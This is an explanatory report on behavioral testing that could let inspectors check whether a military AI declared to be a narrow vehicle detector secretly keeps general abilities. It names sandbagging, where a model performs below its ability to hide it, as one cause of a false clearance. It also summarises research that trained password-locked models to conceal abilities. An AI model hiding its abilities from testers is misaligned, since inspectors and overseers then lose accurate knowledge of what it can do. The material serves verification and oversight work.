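# Testing military AI systems for general capability: what behavioral tests can show

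## Why inspectors would test a military AI system on tasks it was not built for

Behavioral testing means giving an AI system tasks and recording how it performs, to find out what it can do. Military testers use it to measure how well a system does its job. Inspectors could also use it to learn whether the system can do anything else. Suppose a government announces that a piece of software only finds vehicles in aerial photographs. This is the system's declared purpose. An inspector who doubts the statement can give the system out-of-purpose tasks, such as reading a paragraph of text or planning a supply route, and see whether it can do them.

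Generality means competence across many unrelated kinds of task, which is different from skill at any one of them. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is highly skilled and narrow. An assistant that writes passable letters, computer code and photo captions is general, even if specialists do each of those things better.

Until a few years ago, testing a military AI system on tasks it was not built for would have had little point. Engineers who wanted a system to find vehicles built one that could do only that. Today they can build a narrow product on top of a general model.

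### One model behind many products

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers make a large language model by training a very large network on a huge amount of text, and often images, until it can summarize, translate and answer questions about almost any material.

A contractor can turn a general-purpose model into a single-purpose product without removing any of its other abilities. The contractor writes a fixed instruction that the user never sees, such as "List every vehicle in this image, with its position," connects the model to a feed of photographs, and adds software that discards everything in the reply except the vehicle names and coordinates. The contractor may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The soldier sees a map with markers. With a different instruction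 and feed, the same model could sort intercepted messages. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) lists intelligence summaries, target selection, the labeling of satellite imagery and cyber operations among the jobs that once needed separate models and that one base model can now do.

The best-known recent case is Claude, Anthropic's AI model, inside the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project on imagery. The US Government Accountability Office's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* described it as software that detects and identifies objects in pictures and video. Claude, by contrast, sorted and analyzed intelligence on the platform, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI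 and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to draw up and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Anthropic's civilian customers were using models of the same family to write software and draft letters.

Anthropic would not lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and by early October 2026 the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and moved to other models, as BBC News Mundo reported in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). 정 reported that the removal missed an end-of-August target because Claude was in several systems. The Pentagon was searching its own networks for a model it knew was there, and a foreign inspector would have neither advantage.

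The replacements are just as general. GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, planned for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that users can now choose among Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok. They can also save a set of instructions that turns ChatGPT into a tool for one recurring task, such as filling out travel forms, which is the contractor's method on a small scale. Officials have also described early deployments of what *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) calls "military-tuned frontier AI models". Such tuning adds a specialty, and there is no reason to assume that it removes a model's other abilities.

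Nobody presents GenAI.mil as narrow, so an inspector would have no false claim of narrowness to uncover. The difficult case is a general model behind an interface that makes it look like a small network trained for one job, such as detecting vehicles. Engineers train a small vehicle detector from scratch on aerial photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the trucks and tanks. Its last layer has an output for each type of vehicle and a few more for the position of the box. It has never processed text and cannot produce it, so no instruction will make it summarize a report. To add a new vehicle type, its owner must collect photographs and train it again.

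### Why anyone would want narrowness checked

Inspectors would do this mainly because a general model is easy to turn to other uses. A rival state might accept a system that finds vehicles along a border, but object if a software update could let it read captured documents or propose targets. Shoker and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI makes it even harder for adversaries to judge each other's intentions, because possessing the technology reveals little about how its owner plans to use it. They add that without tests, states could bluff about their AI's capabilities or understate them. They also note that behavioral tests can show what a model does with less risk of exposing how it was built. A state that would refuse to share a model's design might therefore agree to have the model tested.

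Reliability is another reason for such tests, and a state might care about it for its own forces. Kane and Chaudhry contrast the narrow systems that the Pentagon has fielded for years, which do one task and stay fixed, with generative models, which do many tasks and change every few months. Test results for generative models therefore soon go out of date. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Heidy Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's purchases of commercial AI, argues in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes.

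Narrow systems also kill people by mistake. In 2003, Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew, although the Patriot was a mature, narrowly scoped system that had been tested for decades. Kane and Chaudhry cite this case. Limiting the breadth of the system's capabilities would not have prevented these deaths. Such a limit is useful because it restricts what else a system could be made to do, which matters most to an adversary and less to the people the system might kill by mistake.

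No treaty or law in force appears to limit how general a military AI system may be. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, is not binding and sets no such limit. The long and so far unsuccessful campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons concerns how far a weapon acts without human control, which is a separate issue because even a very narrow weapon can be fully autonomous. Shoker and colleagues come fairly close with their proposal that states exchange the results of evaluations and of red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. However, their proposal is meant to build mutual confidence and does not cap what a model may be able to do.

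American policy currently favors broadly capable AI systems. Under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, the department is to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders an end to contracts with companies that restrict how the department uses their technology. Inspections to check that military AI is narrow are therefore only a future possibility, and no state has a duty to admit them. The method is still worth working out now, because negotiators can hardly rely on a check that nobody knows how to carry out.

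### What military testers examine today

Existing military testing covers only a system's declared purpose. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on US Air Force practice, distinguishes developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its technical specifications and contract terms, from operational testing, which deals with the tactics and operating concepts for using it. If the contract is for a system that finds vehicles, neither kind of testing gives anyone a reason to check whether it can also read Russian.

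In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time as of 2024, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry call these the most recent public data. The figures measure how well Maven performs its declared task, but not what other tasks it can do.

GAO's October 2026 review counts military AI by "use case", as the Defense Department does, meaning a specific scenario in which someone employs AI. Officials reported 378 use cases as of February 2026 and thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). A count by scenario does not show which model is used, and a single model could account for dozens of entries, so an inspector would want the list organized by model.

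For the same review, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, between June and August 2025. Six respondents had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, as NPR reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO cautioned that ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. An Air Force respondent complained that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to the news blog Bot Mutiny, in *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). An armed service in that position could declare a product narrow in good faith when it was only repeating what the vendor had told it.

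The Pentagon has become less able to test AI systems even for their declared purpose. Kane and Chaudhry write that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. A watchdog review found that, after workforce cuts, weapons have reached troops with undocumented shortfalls (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). In August the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons testing reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. For generative models, the department relies on benchmarks that vendors supply. Congress authorized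 a testing sandbox and a cross-functional evaluation team, but the department had set up neither by August 2026.

Kane and Chaudhry want independent centers to take over testing. Their proposed tests cover accuracy against human analysts, invented answers, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that a model processes. These tests would be a large improvement, but they would still check whether a product does what its vendor claims. Inspectors looking for undeclared abilities would need different tests, and would have to take most of their methods from civilian AI evaluation.

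### Two invented systems and one test

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the difficulty. Their owners declare both to be vehicle recognizers for aerial images. Each system takes a photograph and returns boxes around the vehicles, with a vehicle type and a confidence score for each box.

System A is a small detector that engineers trained from scratch on labeled aerial photographs. It is what its owner says it is.

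System B began as a vision-language model, a general model trained on pictures and text together that could answer written questions about an image. A contractor compressed its weights so that it would run on a drone's computer, and replaced the part that produces text with an output stage that gives only boxes, vehicle types and scores. The modified model may still retain much of what the original learned.

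Suppose an inspector has only black-box access, meaning they may send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights. The inspector photographs a truck and a car beside a large board. The board shows a sum and an instruction to mark only the truck if the sum is right and only the car if it is wrong. Neither system can write a reply, but either could answer through the vehicle it draws a box around.

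System B could mark the correct vehicle on one board by luck. Marking it correctly on twenty boards with different sums practically rules out luck, because guessing between the two vehicles would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576). The inspector must still make sure that no person or outside computer supplied the answers. Once that is established, the result shows that System B can read and do simple arithmetic. Later failures cannot undo this finding, because it is a lower bound on the system's ability. It does not show generality, which requires successes on many unrelated kinds of task, but it contradicts the claim that the system only recognizes vehicles.

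Suppose instead that the system returns the photograph with one box around the truck and another around the car. System A will always do this. System B may well do it too, and there are five possible causes if it does.

| Cause of the failure | What might have happened inside System B |
|---|---|
| The ability is absent | Compression destroyed what the original model knew about reading or arithmetic. |
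| The ability is there, but the test did not elicit it | The last round of training taught the model to box every vehicle in view, and a single photograph is not enough to bring out anything else. |
| The system refused | The original developer trained the model to disregard orders inside images, as a defense against prompt injection, and that training survived. |
| The inputs or outputs blocked it | The camera software shrinks each photograph until the lettering is a blur, or the output stage cannot pass on the model's choice. |
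| Someone or something concealed it | The owner's software spots unusual images and sends them to an ordinary detector, or the model itself performs below its ability. |

A failed test supports the owner's declaration only if the system failed because it lacks the ability. If it failed for another reason, a general model stays in the field with a clean test record. These other causes can also combine, so an inspector who gets around a blurred input may then run into a refusal. A chatbot would usually write that it declines, so the inspector could recognize some of its refusals. System B cannot state that it is refusing, so its refusal looks exactly like System A's inability.

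Each cause calls for a different remedy. Elicitation means getting the best performance a system is capable of through better instructions, worked examples or further training. It can overcome a poorly posed task, and sometimes a refusal. It does little when a camera blurs the text, and the inspector then needs a way to bypass the camera. Concealment, or sandbagging, is the worst of the five, because whoever is hiding the ability can respond to the inspector's methods.

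An inspector who gives up too early and passes System B as narrow has made a false clearance. An inspector can also raise a false alarm. System A might put boxes around boats because the shapes it learned from trucks carry over, and an overeager inspector could mistake this for a second, undeclared skill. A negative result, in which the ability being tested for does not appear, becomes stronger evidence that the system lacks it as the inspector rules out other explanations, innocent or not. Shoker and colleagues doubt that this process can ever be complete for the largest models, since no team has the time to prompt them into showing everything they can do. Some researchers hold that testing can never establish an upper limit on ability.

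## Stating the claim and choosing the tasks

Two honest inspectors could test the same drone against the claim "This system only finds vehicles" and reach opposite verdicts, even though the claim sounds easy to check. One might test the finished product, and the other the neural network inside it. They might also disagree about what counts as a second skill, with one counting the ability to read a single word and the other expecting fluent translation.

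To avoid this, the owner and the inspectors have to fix four things before testing starts. They must name the object under test. They must list the task families, which are sets of similar tasks, such as translating short texts, from which inspectors draw individual test items. They must set a level of performance that counts as competence, and a limit on the effort that inspectors may spend to reach it. For System B, the vision-language model that a contractor turned into a vehicle recognizer, the owner's claim might become:

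> The recognition unit's network scores at most 10 percentage points above guessing in each of twelve listed task families when inspectors test it on newly written items, without the camera software, and may show it up to fifty worked examples per family.

The numbers are invented, and the parties would negotiate the real ones. The clause about effort is the easiest to forget. Without it, an owner could dismiss any success as the product of unreasonable effort, and an inspector who found nothing could always ask for another month. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), notes the same gap in a definition built on human intelligence tests, which doesn't specify whether performance under prompting is enough. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*,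 a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend that testers specify in advance which tools a model may use. A model with web search or a calculator can do things that it cannot do alone.

### Which object the claim covers

Lawyers and engineers often don't distinguish clearly between an AI model and an AI system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions from academic papers and more than 80 official documents. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the way the network's parts connect). A system is the model plus everything around it, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs.

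The split matters because an owner can use it as a defense. Sun and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, answered privacy complaints by saying that its algorithm was neutral and separate from its database of faces. The owner of System B could similarly argue that the declared product cannot read, even if the network can.

An inspector can test the system as fielded, the bare model inside it, or a modified model, which is the same network after someone has retrained it or replaced part of it. The verdict on System B can depend on which of these the inspector tests.

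| Object | What the inspector tests | Likely verdict on System A | Likely verdict on System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System as fielded | The whole product, with its own camera software and output filters | Narrow | Narrow, unless its choice of boxes gives it away |
| Bare model | The network alone, fed with sharp images | Narrow | Uncertain: it may now be able to read the board, but it still returns only boxes |
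| Modified model | The network after a limited amount of retraining, with a new part that produces text | Narrow | General, if compression left the original abilities intact |

The bare model still returns boxes because the contractor's new output stage consists of trained weights, which makes it part of the model under Sun and colleagues' definition. Bypassing the camera software fixes only the blurred lettering.

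The choice of which system to test depends on what the other side fears. If it fears what the drone will do on its next patrol, the test should use the system as fielded. If it fears a software update that lets the drone's computer read captured documents, only a test of the modified model can address that concern. An owner who wants an easy clearance will offer the fielded system for testing.

Some researchers would classify a system by its origin. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) still counts a general-purpose model as general-purpose after someone fine-tunes it for one prediction task, because it relies on the same broad internal representation. By that standard, System B is general even if it fails every test. However, the standard works poorly if compression destroyed the original abilities, and an inspector who can only send photographs cannot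 directly learn a network's history.

A claim about the modified model needs a cap on the modification, because anyone with enough data and computing time could turn even System A into something else, in the extreme case by overwriting all its weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a similar cap for a different purpose. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Inspectors would need a far lower cap, because with a third of the original computing they could teach the network many abilities from scratch, and its later success would be little evidence of what it could do before.

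Owners also modify their systems after an inspection. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, discusses two ways to judge whether a modified model counts as new. Testers can compare ability profiles or individual answers before and after the change, or they can rely on proxies such as how much computing and data the change used. An inspector could keep a sealed set of test images, run it again after each update, and reopen the claim if the answers shift.

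Owners may refuse access to the part that matters most. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed arms control inspections for machines such as military drones, and argued that inspectors should examine only the subsystems relevant to a treaty, since states will rarely open everything. Owners could keep the rest closed, but inspectors would assume that any closed part contains AI. Under a similar rule for narrowness, inspectors would presume that a network is general if its owner allows tests only on the fielded product. This would be hard on the owner of a System A who has ordinary military reasons for secrecy, but it would remove the incentive to offer whatever reveals least when tested.

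### What counts as general

The simplest way to define generality is to count tasks. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) regards a system as general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. System B's users can ask it only for boxes, so its count is one, whatever its weights contain. The count also depends on how finely the tasks are divided. For example, finding vehicles could count as one task, or as three if trucks, tanks and buses are counted separately.

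A profile of ability levels avoids some of this. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces rubrics that grade each test item on 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each demand runs from level 0, where the item does not need the ability, to level 5 and above. A system's ability in one dimension is, roughly, the level at which it succeeds half the time. In one example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four dimensions, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. An inspector can tell from the profile that the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, but could not predict or explain the failure from the average alone.

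A total score can mislead an inspector. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, divided human-like intelligence into ten domains worth 10 percent each. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5, now an old model, a total of 57 percent, with zero for storing long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that such a total lets strength in one domain hide a complete absence in another. Suppose one system earns full marks for visual processing and speed and zero for everything else, while a second earns 2 of the 10 possible percentage points in each domain. Both total 20 percent, but inspectors are looking for weak generalists like the second system, not specialists like the first.

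The parties still have to turn a profile into a verdict, and the pass mark matters more than the averaging formula. Burden and colleagues used Zhou and colleagues' scales to score older language models in four domains: searching for information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. OpenAI's o1 averaged 5.33, GPT-4o averaged 3.90, and a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 averaged 3.68. All three would pass with a mark of 3.5, but only o1 would pass with a mark of 4. Switching between arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means changed these scores by less than 0.15.

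A threshold of 4 would already be too strict for an inspector because it would exclude GPT-4o, which could write code, translate and describe pictures. Burden and colleagues were looking for thresholds that suit a regulator, who wants to cover capable commercial models and exclude the rest. Their table also includes a Llama model with about one billion parameters, small enough for a modest onboard computer, that averaged 1.61. It would fall below every threshold they considered, yet it can read and follow simple instructions. An inspector should therefore set a low threshold for each task family and require success in several families that have little in common.

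The EU's AI Act, which covers civilian AI, defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. In its guidelines, the European Commission concluded that it could not feasibly list those tasks, so it chose a rule of thumb instead. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

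The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, even though it produces text. Nor are models that can only play chess or model the weather. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. Doubtful cases therefore depend on what the model can do, which an inspector has to test anyway. The rule of thumb is of little use in an inspection, because an inspector can't see the amount of training from outside. System B would also fail to meet the rule's language condition, because its output stage can no longer produce language.

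*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) also points out that the Act leaves unclear whether breadth within a single field is enough for a model to count as general. ESM3 is a biology model that designs proteins, predicts their structure and labels their functions. The same question would arise over a military system that finds, counts and tracks vehicles and estimates their speed. The parties should write down whether such closely related skills count. These skills should not count if the parties' concern is that the owner could reuse the system for unrelated work.

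The Act does not govern military systems. *Article 2 Scope*, as amended in 2026, exempts AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A recital reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX extends this to civilian products in military use, modified or not. The exemption refers to systems, so a company that also sells the underlying model to civilians would presumably keep its duties for that model. Negotiators could borrow the Commission's definitions, but they would need their own legal basis for inspections.

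### Building the test set

Inspectors should choose most task families to be far from the system's declared purpose. For a vehicle recognizer, these could include reading, arithmetic, general knowledge and following a new rule. Inspectors should also include a few closer families, such as recognizing boats or buildings, to see how far an accurately declared detector's skill extends to similar tasks, but these should not count toward generality.

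Distant families can also overlap, which makes results harder to interpret. The painted board in the previous section required reading, adding and obeying an instruction at once, so a failure would not show which ability was missing. Separate items can isolate these abilities. One could use a board that names the vehicle to mark, without a sum, and another could demonstrate the rule through example pictures, without writing.

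Within each family, the items should run from trivial to hard, because a system that fails a difficult translation may still understand single words. Harder items should demand more of the ability being tested, not just contain more problems. Zhou and colleagues warn about tests that bundle many easy problems and give credit only if every answer is right. A system that gets each simple sum right 90 percent of the time will get ten in a row right only about 35 percent of the time, and an inspector might wrongly conclude that it is bad at adding.

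Civilian testers keep items unpublished because a model may have seen the answers during training and score too well. This error worries an inspector less, because there is no reason for a pure vehicle detector to have memorized answers to reading tests, so even a memorized answer is suspicious. The greater danger is that the owner obtains the items and trains the system to ignore those particular boards. The parties can agree publicly on the task families and grading rules while inspectors write new items for each visit. Changing the fonts, wording and camera angle, as Burden and colleagues suggest for AI tests generally, makes it harder still for the owner to prepare the system for a specific image.

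Every family needs a baseline for guessing. If a system scores 60 percent on items with two possible answers, it is barely ahead of a coin. The same 60 percent on items with four answers is impressive. A common correction subtracts the guessing rate *c* from the score *p* and divides by what is left above guessing:

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

That gives 0.20 for the two-answer items and 0.47 for the four-answer items. But detectors do not guess at random. System A may always assign higher confidence to the larger vehicle, and if the larger vehicle is the right answer 70 percent of the time, System A will score 70 percent without reading the board. Inspectors can prevent this by photographing the same vehicles several times and changing only the text on the board, so that each vehicle is the right answer equally often.

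Reference systems of known breadth show whether the test works. For System B, inspectors could take a public vision-language model, compress it, replace its text output with a box-only stage, and give it the full set of items. If this known generalist fails every board, a failure by the inspected system is no evidence that it is narrow, but if the generalist passes, the same failure is some evidence. Generalists of several sizes would show how weak a model can be before the test misses it. The reference systems should also include a detector trained from scratch, to show how often a narrow system looks general by accident.

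The match will never be exact, because inspectors do not know how the contractor trained System B, and the contractor's last round of training might hide more capability than theirs did. Inspectors can easily add a human volunteer as another reference. If a person who sees the same shrunken images cannot read the board, the item tests the camera software rather than the network.

### Looking for breadth through boxes and labels

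Ordinary test methods assume that the system can answer a question. The protocol of Burden and colleagues first excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, whether through text, speech or worked examples. This makes sense for a regulator, since nobody can use such a model for many jobs. But an inspector who did the same might dismiss System B before testing it. Burden and colleagues recognize that a narrow output can hide competence, since a model that can output only a yes or a no may be unable to show reasoning outside multiple-choice questions.

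A single box can carry more than one bit of information. Suppose inspectors park 32 similar vans in a lot and paint a different character on each roof. On a board, they write an instruction to mark the van with the first letter of Peru's capital. A choice of one van out of 32 carries five bits, enough for a letter, and the inspectors can request the next letter in a second photograph. In principle, a system that cooperates can spell out whole words this way. A system that guesses will pick the right van about once in 32 attempts.

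System B will probably box all 32 vans instead, so inspectors should record its confidence scores as well as its boxes. It might give the van marked L a score of 0.93 when the answer is L and 0.91 when it is not. In one photograph, a gap that small is not evidence of a connection between the text and the vans. If the gap recurs over many boards, with the same vans and different questions, something in the network is connecting the two.

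Inspectors could also write "ambulance" on the roof of a plain white van in Thai, Arabic and English, then repeat the test with the same characters scrambled. If the real words change the detector's label or score and the scrambled ones don't, the detector has probably learned something about language. Inspectors would need the scrambled versions because a detector trained from scratch can learn that certain marks on a roof go with certain vans without learning what the marks mean.

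Cartoons and side-view silhouettes of trucks give weaker evidence. There is no obvious reason to expect a detector trained only on overhead photographs to box a child's drawing of a truck, so a box there hints at much broader training. But the box does not show that the system can read or reason, and an engineer may have added drawings to the training data to make the detector more robust.

If none of these signs appears, inspectors have learned something about the fielded system but very little about the network. The output stage may use only signals about shape and position, so any information the network extracts from the text never reaches the boxes. The confidence scores may also be too coarse to show a small effect. Testing the reference systems would show whether a stronger generalist with the same output stage fails in the same way. To test a claim about the bare or modified model,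 inspectors therefore need an agreed way around the output stage, such as access to the signals just before it or permission to attach a text output.

### How many tests a claim needs

Some claims take little testing to check, others take a lot, and a few can't be checked at all. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) worked out mathematically when a limited number of questions can establish what a model does across a whole task family. They treat the model as a black box that stays fixed during testing.

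Their first setting has *m* environments, each a source of test items with its own mix. An environment could be a task family, or one set of conditions such as night photographs. The tester wants to know the model's error rate in every environment to within a margin ε. Unless something links the environments, the number of samples has to grow as *m*/ε². For twelve families and a margin of 10 percentage points, the expression gives 12/0.1², or 1,200. Halving the margin to 5 points gives 4,800, and doubling the number of families doubles the figure. These figures leave out a constant factor, so they show only how the number of samples grows.

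The proof is like working out which way each coin in a row is bent, when each is bent slightly toward heads or tails, independently of the others. Finding out which way one coin leans takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, and those tosses give no information about the next coin. Choosing which coin to toss based on earlier results does not get around this requirement. Wu and colleagues note that finding only the worst environment is just as hard. By symmetry, so is finding the best one, and inspectors searching for a hidden skill are looking for the family where the system does best. The bound concerns abilities barely distinguishable from guessing, so inspectors can still quickly detect the ability of a system that marks the right vehicle on nearly every board.

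Environments that overlap require less testing. Suppose inspectors want a vehicle recognizer's error rate in each of twelve patrol areas, and the areas differ only in their share of night photographs, from 20 to 80 percent. They can draw one pool of photographs, half day and half night, and use every answer for all twelve areas. For an area where 80 percent of photographs are taken at night, they weight each night answer by 1.6 (0.8/0.5) and each day answer by 0.4 (0.2/0.5).

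Wu and colleagues measure how well one pool can stand in for all the environments with a number *V*, the χ²-radius. It is zero when the environments are identical, and at most 0.36 in this example. The samples needed then grow no faster than

(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/δ) / ε²

where δ is the accepted chance that the procedure misses its margin somewhere. The number of environments now appears only inside a logarithm. With δ at 5 percent, going from 12 areas to 120 raises the expression by about 40 percent, where the cost without overlap would rise tenfold.

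Inspectors want task families that have little in common, but such families share few test items. A photograph of a Russian sentence, for example, cannot also serve as a route-planning problem. Pooling will therefore save work across fonts, lighting and camera angles within a family, but not much across families. Testing a sample of families might be enough if a general system that can do one unfamiliar task can usually do several. That assumption about how AI systems work does not follow from the theorem, and the best way to check it is with reference systems.

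The claims that no practical number of tests can settle are rules without exceptions, such as "the system never obeys written instructions." Suppose a board has 20 panels, each black or white, so it can show 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, patterns. One detector ignores them all, while another ignores all but a single secret pattern, which switches on its ability to read. An inspector who tries 262,144 patterns, a quarter of the total, will miss the secret one three times out of four. With 40 panels, a quarter of the patterns is about 275 billion, and real photographs can vary in far more ways than that.

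Wu and colleagues proved a general version of this for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The limit holds even if the tester knows that the circuit is small, because a small circuit can recognize a secret pattern. The researchers expect similar limits for neural networks but have not proved them.

Knowing a system's structure can make even a strict rule testable. Suppose an inspector knows that a device computes a parity rule, which checks whether an odd number of panels in some fixed group are black. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all patterns. If the device follows the wrong rule, testing 20 random patterns will reveal the error in all but about one case in a million. An inspector who can only send photographs to System B knows nothing comparable about how it works. This section therefore opened with a claim about the network's maximum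 score on newly written items, not a claim that it can never read.

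## Drawing out ability with prompts, tools and more computing time

A system's first score on an unfamiliar test is often lower than the best it could do. Inspectors can narrow this difference, called the elicitation gap, without changing the system's weights. They can repair faults in the test, reword the task, show worked examples, add software tools, or allow more attempts and more computing time. The steps that need the least computing time should come first, because a long run is wasted if the scoring software rejects correct answers.

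### How testers organize the work

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an early set of elicitation guidelines in March 2024. They sort failures by how easily a tester could fix them. Spurious failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, have little to do with ability, and a small fix removes them on every task. Testers should fix these even in the final test. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical idea, have no obvious fix, so testers should work on them with practice tasks but leave them uncorrected in the final test. METR called a third group tradeoffs, because a fix for one task may worsen performance on another. For instance, a model that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task.

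METR also let testers count a run with a spurious failure as a success. That is a reasonable precaution for a company worried about underestimating a dangerous model, but an inspector should not copy it, because a refusal would then count as proof of an ability that nobody has seen. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) turned similar advice into a checklist in July 2025, which AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarizes. An inspector would carry out its main steps in roughly this order:

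1. Record a baseline, such as the score the model gets from a plain request.
2. Decide what kind of analysis the results must support, and try the setup in a small pilot study.
3. Find and fix gross failures, and check that the model is using its tools properly.
4. Work through the known prompting techniques, including chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.
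5. Keep the items used for tuning apart from those used for the final score.
6. Report failures as well as successes in a common format, so that colleagues do not repeat a dead end.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper builds on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST and on AISI's protocol, adding figures to the fifth step. The Network recommends that testers set aside two to five items to experiment with freely, use 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent unseen until tuning is over. It considers failure to separate these sets among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

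This mistake could produce a false alarm. Suppose a narrow detector picks at random between two vehicles, and an inspector tries 40 wordings on the same 20 boards. Each wording has about a 2 percent chance of getting 15 or more boards right. If the wordings behave independently, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one of them will score that high. The inspector might then announce that the detector can read. On fresh boards, the same wording would get only about half right.

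### Faults, refusals and wording

Testers find many faults by reading individual runs. For METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a tester looked at tasks where one setup had done far worse than another and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. A similar fault in testing System B would be grading software that rejects a box around the correct truck because the box is slightly too large. Finding such a fault takes little more than staff time.

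A low score may also come from a degraded copy of the model. The International Network warns that a provider's settings or compression can degrade a model without anyone noticing, and advises testers to compare a few early results with published scores. A secret military system has no published scores, but the owner will have figures for how many vehicles it finds. If the unit under test finds far fewer, the inspector should ask for another before testing anything else.

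Refusals are harder to remove without further training. Inspectors can reword a request over several rounds, but the Network knows of no robust way to avoid unintended refusals. With a chatbot, they can at least count the refusals and see whether a new wording reduces them.

Rewording the prompt also helps when a model misinterprets the task, as does showing it a few solved examples before the real item. Both methods take little effort. Testing a new wording requires one more pass through the tuning items, and another language model can write the variants. It is difficult to measure how much hidden ability these methods recover in an ordinary model, because nobody knows its true level.

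Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues solved that problem in *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, by hiding known abilities in language models. They trained some models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They made the abilities of other models harder to recover by using circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when the password is missing. Then they tried to recover the abilities without the password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked with both kinds of model, but steering, which adds a chosen signal to the network's internal activity, did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models.

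Choosing between a truck and a car is closer to a multiple-choice question than to writing code, which is mildly encouraging for an inspector who can only show boards to System B. One likely reason for the difference is that even a little knowledge can tip a choice between options, while a working program needs many correct steps in a row. But these were language models with artificial locks, they could reply in text, and no contractor had replaced their output stage.

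### Scaffolds and tools

A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated attempts. A simple one lets the model take an action, such as running a command, shows it the result, and repeats. More elaborate scaffolds make the model write a plan first, or use a second copy of the model to criticize the first copy's work. They help when a model has the skills a task needs but loses track of the task as a whole.

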